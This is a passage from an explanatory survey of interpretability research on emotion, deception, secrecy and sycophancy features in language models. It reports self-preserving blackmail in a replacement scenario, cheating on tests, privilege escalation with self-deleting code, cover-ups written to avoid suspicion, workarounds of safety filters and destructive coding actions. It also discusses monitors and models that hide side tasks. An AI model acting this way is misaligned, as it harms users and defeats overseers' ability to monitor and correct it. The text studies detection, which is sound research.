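| 1M/504227 | "be" in phrases such as "want to be" | below second | second |
| 1M/594453 | the word "alone" | below second | third |

The activation ranks leave out several features that fire strongly on the marker at the start of every text.

The solitude feature is active from the word "alone" onwards. The sadness feature is active on "John feels", although the text hasn't mentioned sadness, so the model has already inferred a likely emotion by its middle layer. Since the solitude feature also has a large effect of its own, Templeton and colleagues conclude that later layers still use what John said, along with the inferred emotion.

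The comparison with "happy" is easy because the model only has to tell an unpleasant emotion from a pleasant one. Someone who wants to be alone might also be tired, angry or busy, and other features might matter more if the alternative to "sad" were "tired". The sadness feature could also be reacting to a general association between being alone and being sad, without tracking John in particular. Ending the prompt with "Mary feels" would help to test this.

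### From trade-offs to guilt

The inner conflict feature, 1M/284095, shows how emotional and unemotional concepts can lie close together in a dictionary. One part of its neighbourhood contains features for balancing trade-offs, near others for opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are in another part, relatively far from these. Templeton and colleagues found no clean clusters here, unlike around the immunology feature. A text can therefore involve concepts close to inner conflict without being emotional, for example when a judge weighs two principles. (The next section returns to this feature in an experiment with a supposedly forgotten word.)

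### Why disgust and surprise are harder to recognise

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used public dictionaries to study seven models: two versions of Gemma 2, four of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled their own emotion as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. They gave each model a text followed by "the emotion implied is:" and took the highest-scoring of the six words as its answer.

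Averaged over the models, the F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness, but only 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise. To explain the difference, Shu and colleagues looked for features that influence particular emotions. They took the features most active on texts about an emotion, set each one to zero at the last token, and measured the change w in the score of each emotion word. They then calculated how evenly each feature's effects were spread:

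$$p_e = \frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'} |w_{e'}|} \qquad\qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{e} p_e \log p_e$$

Here p<sub>e</sub> is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on emotion e, and H is the normalised entropy. H is 0 for a feature that affects only one emotion and 1 for a feature that affects all six equally. A feature that changes the score of "fear" by 0.8 and each of the other five scores by 0.04 has an H of 0.46. The researchers kept the group of features with low entropy, then narrowed it to the smallest set with nearly the full effect, which left an average of 251 features per model.

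Fear depended on a few features with strong effects, while disgust depended on more features with weaker effects. Shu and colleagues think this partly explains why models do poorly on disgust. It can't be the whole explanation, because surprise, like fear, had a concentrated set of features but was the hardest emotion, while sadness had a more scattered set and was fairly easy.

Confusion between emotions fits the results better. Disgust features tended to be active on the same texts as anger features, with a correlation of 0.48, and surprise features on the same texts as joy features, with a correlation of 0.30. When the researchers copied the activations of disgust features into texts about other emotions, the model's answer often changed to "anger" instead of "disgust". Some of this overlap may come from the texts, since people who describe something disgusting are often angry about it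 too. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that one label per text can't capture this.

In some models, disgust also split into two kinds, one for contamination and bodily aversion and the other for people who break social norms. The second seems especially easy to confuse with anger.

Emotion features had much more influence in later layers. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the earliest ones changed fewer than 20% of correct answers, while ablating those in the final layers changed up to about 80%. The model may still understand the emotion before the final layers. A feature just before the output may only help produce the word "fear", while an earlier one may represent what the writer was afraid of.

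### Strengthening the weak features

Multiplying the activations of disgust features by up to 8 raised the F1 score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and left the scores for most other emotions unchanged. Doing the same to surprise features worsened recognition of nearly every emotion. These features are weakly active on many texts about other emotions, so amplifying them pushed "surprise" above the correct answer.

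Shu and colleagues then used labelled texts to learn a separate multiplier for each selected feature, without changing the model's weights. The following F1 values are their published scores averaged over the seven models. EmoEvent is a collection of texts that was not used to learn the multipliers.

| Method | Disgust | Surprise | All six emotions | EmoEvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
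| Examples in the prompt | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Steering with emotion vectors | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Learned feature multipliers | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The multipliers did best on the main dataset, especially for surprise, but emotion vectors did slightly better on EmoEvent. Unlike the multipliers, the vectors also made some models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

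Learned multipliers could improve the scores just by correcting a tendency to answer "anger" too often. Shu and colleagues partly checked for this by removing texts with words that gave away the label and balancing the number of texts per emotion. The multipliers still raised the average F1 from 0.54 to 0.65. Obvious word cues are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model can still choose one answer too often on a balanced set of texts. A useful comparison would be to add a constant to the score of each emotion word, which could correct this tendency without changing any feature.

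### How emotion vectors differ from dictionary features

An emotion vector is a direction that researchers build for an emotion they have chosen in advance. Anthropic developed the method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated it on Gemma 2 27B. It has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in total. The instructions forbid it to name the emotion.
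2. The model under study reads the stories. For each story, the researchers average its residual-stream activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They average the results over all stories about one emotion, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. They remove the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably have nothing to do with emotion.

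An emotion vector has a name from the start, unlike a dictionary feature, but starting from a name is also its main weakness. The method produces a vector for any label, whether or not the model has a separate concept for it, and the vector includes anything else that the stories about that emotion share. If most stories about desperation involve debt, for example, the "desperate" vector will partly represent debt. An emotion vector also gives a positive or negative reading on every token, whereas a dictionary feature is off on most tokens.

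### What emotion vectors do in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that emotion vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the stated dose rises to a life-threatening level and the rest of the prompt stays the same, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

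The vectors also affect behaviour. Anthropic gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the model tended to prefer those that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with such a vector while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

In another experiment, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time, though the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. Moderate steering with "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

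Steering with the same two vectors changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Steering away from "calm" produced cheating along with outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed. In those cases, a person who read only the text would miss the change.

### How much of this is just vocabulary

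Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, meaning how pleasant they are, and arousal, meaning how intense they are. Anthropic found that its emotion vectors also differ mainly along these two dimensions. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 between the vectors' main dimension and human ratings of valence, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated.

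Dictionary features show a similar pattern. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, collected the features that fire on English and Chinese words associated with 26 emotions, in a Gemma model and a Llama model. Their activations were organised by valence and arousal in both languages. But the English set for Gemma contained 8,249 features, about half of the dictionary, so most of them can't be specific to emotion. The mapping method also used the emotion labels, which probably made the pattern clearer.

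A deeper problem is that much of this structure is already present in the words. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings in Gemma's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the language model with static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together. Averaging a story's word vectors was enough to identify which of twelve emotions it was about 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. The stories didn't name the emotion, but a story about grief still uses words that are common in other stories about grief.

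Recognising the emotion in a story is therefore weak evidence that a model has an abstract concept of it. The Tylenol test is better evidence, because the wording stays almost the same. Barenholtz also accepts that this comparison does not address the steering results. However, not every steering result shows a change in behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found the expected response in all nine models it tested, but it mainly measured how far the target emotion's activation rose. Adding an emotion's direction would normally increase the reading along that direction.

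### Guilt over emptied files

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a feature Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model worked on a task during training. The task involved deleting files, but because of a bug the model had no tool for deleting them. It decided to empty the files instead, and the feature fired while it considered this.

Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. Anthropic was concerned because training would reward the model for getting around an implied restriction even though the model represented doing so as wrong, and the model might apply what it learned to other situations.

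Anthropic found the episode with an automated search that flagged a transcript if a chosen feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out uninteresting ones, such as fiction about guilty characters, before people reviewed the most worrying groups. A search like this can find unusual episodes, but it can't show how often guilt features activate when a model breaks a rule. The model emptied the files despite the feature's activation, and the episode doesn't show that the feature influenced that decision.

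### Why calm can be dangerous

Anthropic tested how emotion vectors affect destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete or overwriting another programmer's work. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action and had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview continue them many times. Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

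The pattern also appeared without steering. Features for pleasant emotions were more active, and those for unpleasant emotions less active, in the steps before a destructive action than at similar moments when the model stopped to think. Anthropic suggests that the effect resembles how people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act.

This seems to conflict with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating. The models and tasks differ, but "calm" and "peaceful" mean nearly the same thing, so a developer couldn't make a model safer just by making it calmer. In the coding sessions, the benefit seems to come from stopping to think. Vectors for "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist", which are personality traits rather than emotions, also increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.

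Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. On this view, the model represents something like "running out of options while under pressure". People describe such situations in the language of desperation, so the "desperate" vector overlaps with the representation that causes the behaviour. This would explain why paranoia and perfectionism have the same effect, since both suggest a situation that calls for care.

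Another of Peiris's arguments is less convincing. When Claude Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved, the "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts, and the "satisfied" vector rose when the model presented its final, incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to reconcile with functional emotions, meaning internal states that affect behaviour as emotions do. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right, so this result fits both views.

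Peiris proposes a test that would need little new work: checking the emotion vectors in two episodes in which the model covered up its own wrongdoing. Anthropic analysed these episodes with dictionary features but reported no emotion vectors for them. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were strongly active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most serious misbehaviour. Researchers could also check whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector rises. If they do, desperation is less likely to be the cause of the cheating.

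### Whether the model feels anything

The sadness feature in the first example fired because of John, which is not evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet was sad. According to Anthropic, emotion vectors also represent the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, a fictional person or the assistant, and they mostly reflect the current passage rather than a lasting mood. In the blackmail experiment, the "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's anxious emails, before it became active for the model's own part.

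The steering experiments show that the vectors affect the model's behavior as well as representing emotion concepts. Anthropic therefore calls these states functional emotions, but says that none of its findings show whether a language model feels anything. In the system card, it declines to treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience. It adds that even if the model's welfare did matter morally, it would probably be a mistake to interpret the readings as one would interpret signs of emotion in a person. The same caution applies to emotion-related features that activate when a user asks a model about itself.

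Other researchers make similar distinctions. Shu and colleagues write that their features reflect statistical patterns and do not imply human-like emotional reasoning. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the strongest evidence so far is for concepts of emotion rather than for complete artificial emotions.

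## Features for deception, secrecy, manipulation and power-seeking

The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet contain features for betrayal, hidden plans, manipulation and secrecy. Researchers hope that such features will eventually reveal when a model is deceiving someone. The results of two later tests seem to conflict. In a study built on a hidden-role game, features labelled as deception were mostly inactive while models lied. In early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, features for manipulation and concealment were active while the model covered up its rule-breaking.

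### Names taken from stories about people

Templeton and colleagues present five features of this kind:

| Feature | Name | What its top-activating examples describe |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/29589962 | treacherous turns | a buyer who changes the terms once a deal is complete; a website that brings in advertisements once it dominates its market; a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession |
| 34M/24580545 | biding time, hiding strength | a man who waits years for revenge; an army that is still too weak to fight back |
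| 34M/21750411 | influence and manipulation | staying on a boss's radar; getting back on an official's good side |
| 1M/268551 | secrecy or discreetness | covert operations; an anonymous donation; secret court orders |
| 34M/18151534 | self-improving AI | AI systems that program better versions of themselves |

Only the last feature is about AI. Most examples for the other features read like film dialogue, news commentary or forum comments about people and companies. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI system that has been cooperating turns against its developers once it is strong enough. The feature with that name fires on the same pattern in business and law, and none of its printed examples involves an AI. The influence feature fires on ordinary career advice as well as manipulation, and the secrecy feature fires on modest donors as well as covert operations.

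Templeton and colleagues aren't surprised that these features exist, because the model's training text is full of betrayal and killer robots. They consider it more useful to ask when the features fire.

The examples also suggest why these features might be poor lie detectors. In most of them, somebody talks openly about deception, such as a character who announces that he has been biding his time. Most lies, however, look like honest statements. "I have never seen this file" reads the same whether or not it is true. A feature for talk of deception could therefore activate throughout a spy novel but not during an actual lie. A feature for deceiving would have to respond to a mismatch between what the model writes and what it represents as true.

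### From knowing about lies to lying

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world. Top-activating examples are evidence only that a model knows about lies. Steering can provide evidence that it is capable of lying, since steering can make it lie. Showing that a model lies in practice requires examples from ordinary use and some reason to think that its false statements aren't mistakes.

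When Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The plan appeared in a scratchpad, where the model could reason before answering. This supports the feature's name, because a direction found in text about other people's secrets also made the model write a plan to keep one, but it is a single example at an exaggerated strength.

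A feature for scam emails, 34M/15460472, had a similar effect. The unmodified model refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, saying this could be fraud. With the feature clamped to 10 times its maximum, it wrote an urgent email asking the recipient to send $1,000,000 to a bank account. The model could already write a scam email, and steering overrode its training to refuse.

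Features for harmful topics can also contribute to good behaviour. Templeton and colleagues looked for the features that led the model to refuse a question about how to make an illegal drug. The feature with the highest attribution for the word "cannot" was a general harm feature, which fires on texts about drugs, card theft, violence and abuse. A monitor that treated every activation of this feature as a warning would also flag correct refusals.

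### The forgotten word

Templeton and colleagues also tried to correct an untruthful answer. They asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had. A transformer can't do this, because the word remains in the conversation it processes for every new token.

They then checked which features were active just before the model's final reply and noticed 1M/284095, the inner conflict feature described in the previous section. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping 1M/560566, a feature that represents openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

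Templeton and colleagues cite this as an advantage of dictionaries over probes, which require researchers to choose a concept in advance. Someone looking for deception would probably have built a probe for lying and might not have thought of inner conflict. The steering strength was fairly modest compared with the 5 or 10 times the maximum activation used in many of their other experiments.

It is less clear that the original answer was a lie. The steered model could explain why forgetting was impossible, so the model had the relevant knowledge but may not have used it when it first replied. People often say "forget I said that" without meaning it literally, and "done" is a polite response. The inner conflict feature might also be active before honest answers to awkward requests. Researchers could test whether it detects deception by comparing its activation on many requests that the model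 can fulfil with its activation on many that it can only pretend to fulfil.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), a group of independent researchers, ran a larger test in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted a party game in which players are secretly split into two teams. The model plays the hidden leader of the smaller team, which wins if the other players elect that leader president. It reads a made-up record of the earlier rounds that ends with the other players demanding to know its team. Under the rules, players may not lie in speeches, but nobody enforces this and a new president can pardon a lie.

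All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once. So did all six models tested on a version with teams of snails and slugs instead of political parties. The researchers ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, so the rates are very uncertain. A model that lies a quarter of the time would lie in both of two trials about 6% of the time. The lowest published rate is for Grok 3, with two lies in ten trials, but the researchers also state that only two of ten Grok trials remained after an account was closed, so this rate is hard to interpret.

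The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. Lying under these instructions is closer to bluffing in poker than to deceiving a user. The game is therefore weak evidence that models deceive people without such instructions, but it is a convenient way to collect false statements and see which features are active when models make them.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had 38 models play the game but studied features only in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, which have public dictionaries. They chose features by their automated labels. In Gemma 2, the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only feature 5665, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

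Researchers tried to stop Llama from lying by adjusting more than 100 features related to deception, on a scale from −1 to +1, but the model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas with the same method did stop the model from mentioning the fruit.

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automated labels are inadequate, or that strategic lying depends on computations spread over many features. Both are plausible, but the steering results are weaker evidence than the number of features suggests. Turning a deception feature up should make a model lie more, so continued lying at +1 does not count against the label. Turning a feature down is a fairer test, but it removes nothing if the feature is already off during a lie. The comparison with bananas is also somewhat unfair, because blocking a few words is enough to stop a model from mentioning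 bananas but not from lying, which it can do in many ways using ordinary words.

There are at least two possible explanations for why the deception features in Gemma 2 did not fire on the model's speech. The rules in the prompt describe the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", so an accurately labelled deception feature should fire at least there. If the features did not fire there either, their labels are probably wrong or too broad. If they fired on the rules but not on the model's speech, they may represent deception as a topic without tracking whether the model itself is deceiving. The secrecy feature is similarly hard to interpret, because it may reflect the model's intention to hide its role or merely the prompt's many mentions of hidden roles and secret loyalties.

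DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared each feature's average activation when the model made the illegal trade and when it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters in their plots. But the features that best separated them included ones for quantities in structured data, financial transactions and code that executes trades. These may only indicate that a trade is taking place. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about one, so this experiment does not show that the features can detect deception.

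### Searching Claude's training for deception

Anthropic used a different approach to look for bad behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task). An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for each concept, and the researchers used these to find the corresponding features, so they were not limited to searching a list of labels for the word "deception". They also added features that had stood out in earlier investigations.

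They then applied the search described in the previous section to samples of the model's training sessions, with the threshold at the 99th percentile. Flagging is only a rough first step, because by design about 1% of ordinary sessions exceed each feature's threshold. If a developer monitored 50 features that fired independently, about 40% of ordinary sessions would exceed at least one threshold (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). Longer sessions are also more likely to be flagged, since the highest activation is taken over more tokens.

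Anthropic therefore filtered out sessions in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This removed much of the kind of text that Templeton and colleagues had used to name their features. The filter seems to rely on how a session reads, so if a model hid its actions behind harmless-looking text, the filter might discard the session even if the features fired.

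In one flagged session, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work, which it eventually found. In another, features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as the model got around a restriction on which tools it could use. Looking for grading criteria is closer to cheating than to manipulating a person, so the "strategic manipulation" label fits only loosely.

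Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way but never used the feature activations as a training signal. This is a sensible precaution, because a model trained to keep such features inactive might learn to misbehave without activating them.

These sessions show that features can lead researchers to real problems, but each session was selected because a feature fired strongly and a person then found the behaviour worrying. Anthropic's description of the method doesn't give a false-alarm rate (the share of flagged sessions that turned out to be harmless) or a miss rate, which would require a set of sessions already known to contain deception.

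### Two cover-ups

Anthropic separately examined two sessions in which the model broke a rule and then hid the fact. Both came from the company's internal use of earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic had not seen such cover-ups in the final version. (These are the two episodes in which Peiris suggested checking the emotion vectors.)

In the first case, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to remove itself afterwards and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for backdoors and malware were active while it planned this. The "strategic manipulation" feature fired during the clean-up, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as the model wrote the line that activated the workaround.

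In the second, the model had instructions not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted this answer without mentioning how it had found it. To avoid suspicion, it also stated a wider margin of error than necessary.

In the second case, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which fits the view that the search was an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active when the model chose the margin of error. If these features had only reflected the session's general topic, they would probably have been active from the start.

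However, a person reading the model's reasoning could have noticed both problems without the features. In the first session, the model called its plan "sneaky". In the second, it wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The researchers also knew about the cover-up before they interpreted the features. A large dictionary may well contain a few sinister-sounding features that are active in almost any long session. Anthropic could check this in similar sessions where the model removes temporary code for honest reasons.

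A third session is better evidence that features can reveal something the text doesn't. A safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy fired while it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither. But the output of another interpretability tool, which translates activations into sentences and sometimes produces false details, suggested that the model considered its solution legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model's getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. On this reading, a secrecy feature can accurately indicate what the model is doing without showing any intent to deceive.

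In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for users, and that its internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. For the September card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found it working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. It found no long-term strategic deception. These results are less reassuring if the monitoring misses much deception, and the same card rates the model among the most capable tested so far at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If models learn to keep their plans out of their written reasoning, signals from their activations will become more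 valuable.

### Why both results can be true

The game study tested the features' sensitivity by checking whether they fired on known lies. Anthropic instead searched training sessions for places where features fired strongly, then checked whether the model was misbehaving there. A feature that misses many lies can still turn up striking examples of misbehavior in such a search.

Suppose 20 out of 100,000 sessions contain a cover-up, and a feature exceeds its threshold in 5 of these 20 and in 1% of the others. The search would flag about 1,005 sessions. If the later filtering worked perfectly, reviewers would see five convincing cover-ups and could reasonably call the method useful. Another group that started from the 20 cover-ups would find the feature below its threshold in 15 of them and could reasonably call it unreliable.

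The two groups also chose their features differently. Automated labels come from texts, and most texts about deception are stories and discussions. Contrastive pairs can instead compare a model that hides something with one that doesn't, and features chosen using such pairs are more likely to respond to the behaviour itself.

The game also permitted and rewarded lying, so the models may have represented it as good play, whereas in the cover-ups the model had broken an actual restriction. A feature that represents deception as wrongdoing could therefore be active in the cover-ups but not in the game. Researchers could test this explanation by having a model tell the same lie twice, once as a move in a game and once to a user who is relying on the answer.

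Claude Mythos Preview is much more capable than Gemma 2 or Llama 3.3 70B and may represent its own behaviour in more detail. The cover-ups provide little evidence about steering, since Anthropic didn't report turning the features down to see whether the model became honest. The results of such a test might have been hard to interpret anyway, because turning the unsafe code feature either up or down suppressed risky behaviour.

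### Probes trained on lies

If the problem were only that the labels are bad, a classifier trained on the whole dictionary should detect lies well. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on Gemma 2 27B. They trained probes on 1,000 examples covering three kinds of deception: making something up, leaving something out and exaggerating. Some probes read the model's ordinary activations, and others read the 131,072 features of a public dictionary for the same layer. The researchers then tested both on four other kinds of lie. The following are the AUC values for the standard linear probe, where guessing gives 0.5:

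| What the model lies about | Ordinary activations | Dictionary features | Ordinary activations, same kind of lie in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| The answer to a question, in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Whether it has dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The dictionary made almost no difference. It preserved most of the information about lying that was in the activations, but didn't make that information easier to use. Both kinds of probe did poorly on lies unlike those in their training data.

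The last column shows that this wasn't because the activations lacked information about lying. The probes in that column were trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. They also had the advantage of reading the model's activations after a follow-up question asking whether its last answer had been deceptive. Probes of the same kind on dictionary features scored within 0.03 of the values in the table.

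On the last kind of lie, the ordinary probes did worse than guessing, tending to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. The effect was stronger in Mistral Small 3.1, where the linear probe had an AUC of about 0.14. Reversing its answers would have made it a fairly good detector, with an AUC of 0.86. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a model represents plain fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in nearly opposite ways. A more modest explanation is that the probe learned a feature of style, since made-up stories tend to contain more confident detail than denials of knowledge.

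If one feature represented every kind of deception, the probes could have relied on it and would probably have transferred better. More varied training data did not solve the problem either, since on Mistral Small 3.1, probes trained on all three kinds of deception did not do best on any of the four tests. For Anthropic's search, this suggests that features chosen with one set of contrastive pairs may work well for similar behaviour but miss other kinds of deception entirely.

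### Keeping a secret on request

Transcoders gave a more encouraging result, although for a narrower behaviour. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied Qwen3-4B with transcoders that each imitate part of a single layer. They gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. Most people would call this discretion, since the model was following instructions and could keep the secret without saying anything false.

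The researchers traced which features connected words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the answer, and kept the 112 that could reverse the model's choice when steered. On 100 prompts, they then steered the ten that appeared most often by adding or subtracting five times each feature's current activation. A feature with an activation of 2 would go to 12 or −8.

Turning the ten features down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it secret. Turning them up made the model keep the word secret in only 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, and made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. The features therefore seem necessary for keeping the secret at the strengths tested, but turning them up does not reliably make the model more secretive.

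Two of the ten features had especially many connections to the others: one for secrets and confidentiality, and one for obscuring information. Turning down just these two revealed the word every time, compared with an average of 45.8% of the time for 28 pairs drawn from the other eight.

These comparisons have two limitations. Lim and colleagues drew all their control features from the same list of 112, so they didn't test features unrelated to secrecy. The steering method also favoured the ten most common features over their controls, because it multiplied a feature's activation by five, which has no effect on prompts where the feature is inactive. This affects the comparison between pairs less, since all the features in it were common.

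The result still helps to explain the other studies. Secrecy features changed behaviour in Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen3-4B, and one fired reliably in the game when the deception features didn't. Secrecy may be easier for a model to represent because it is often explicit in the prompt. To represent a lie, the model has to compare its answer with the information it has, and the prompt may not indicate that the answer is false.

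### How to find a feature for lying

Contrastive pairs are a promising way to look for deception features, but they have to be chosen carefully. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* uses 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts. In each pair, a model with a hidden objective conceals it in one answer and admits to it in the other. This is closer to real deception than searching automated labels for the word "lie". But the model also uses different words when it conceals the objective than when it admits to it, so some of the 43 features may respond only to the wording.

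The hidden-role game could provide a cleaner set of examples. Researchers could tell a model that it is either a snail or a slug, and have it state that it is one or the other:

| The model's real team | It states that it is a snail | It states that it is a slug |
|---|---|---|
| Snails | true | lie |
| Slugs | lie | true |

A feature that fires on both lies and on neither true statement can't be responding only to the assigned team or only to the words of the answer. Such a feature can exist only if the model has already compared the team with the answer, just as detecting some security flaws requires comparing two separate lines of code. The next step would be to check whether the same feature fires when a model lies about something unrelated, such as whether it has run a test. The probes transferred poorly, which suggests that it might not.

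## Sycophancy features

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them rather than what is accurate. A sycophantic model may flatter the user or abandon a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that a single sycophancy score hides differences such as whether a model is seeking approval or avoiding conflict. The best-known sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet clearly produces flattery, but it is much less clear whether any known feature represents abandoning a correct answer to please the user.

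### Three features, one of them for flattery

Templeton and colleagues describe three features related to sycophancy. The sycophantic praise feature, 1M/847723, fires on grovelling compliments, such as a toast to Emperor Nero. The "me too" feature, 34M/19922975, fires when people say they share someone's experience, such as wearing braces or being an orphan. The sarcastic praise feature, 34M/19415708, fires on mock compliments, such as a forum comment regretting that someone's massive intellect is wasted on the site.

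Of the three features that Templeton and colleagues describe, only the one for sycophantic praise is clearly about flattery. The "me too" feature represents fellow feeling, which is often sincere, although an AI model would be lying if it claimed to share a human experience such as wearing braces. The third feature represents sarcastic praise, which is an insult and would annoy a model's users. In their longer list of safety-relevant features, Templeton and colleagues put "me too" under deception and social manipulation, and sarcastic praise under bias and misinformation.

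Even the flattery examples come from dialogue between people, so they can't show how the feature behaves when an AI assistant answers a user.

### "Stop and smell the roses"

To test the praise feature, Templeton and colleagues had a user claim to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and ask for the model's opinion. The unmodified model gently corrected the user, saying that the idiom dated back to at least the 1800s. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model called the saying new and the user "an unmatched genius", and predicted that the saying would go down in history.

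*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's claim when the model would otherwise have given a different answer. For example, if the user says 5 and the model would otherwise have said 6, answering 5 is sycophantic agreement. If the model would have said 5 anyway, the agreement is genuine. Sycophantic praise means exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the answer is right.

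The praise feature might cause both the praise and the missing correction. Alternatively, it might cause only the praise, which then makes a correction less likely because it is awkward to call someone a genius for a saying and then add that the saying is centuries old. The user also asked the model to judge their own work, which invites praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what users have contributed, and cites evidence that praise and agreement have separable mechanisms inside models.

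A simple arithmetic problem would be a better test. Suppose a user says that 17 × 3 is 41. If the clamped model calls this a brilliant attempt but corrects the answer to 51, the feature represents a style. If the model accepts 41, the feature also affects agreement. The roses example can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Features chosen by keyword

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, studied agreement directly. They gave six models multiple-choice questions and added a suggestion from either the user or a Stanford professor. The suggested option was never the one the model had chosen without a suggestion, and on questions with a correct answer it was always wrong. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that four of the models abandoned for the suggested one:

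| Model | User, no reasoning | User, with reasoning | Professor, no reasoning | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
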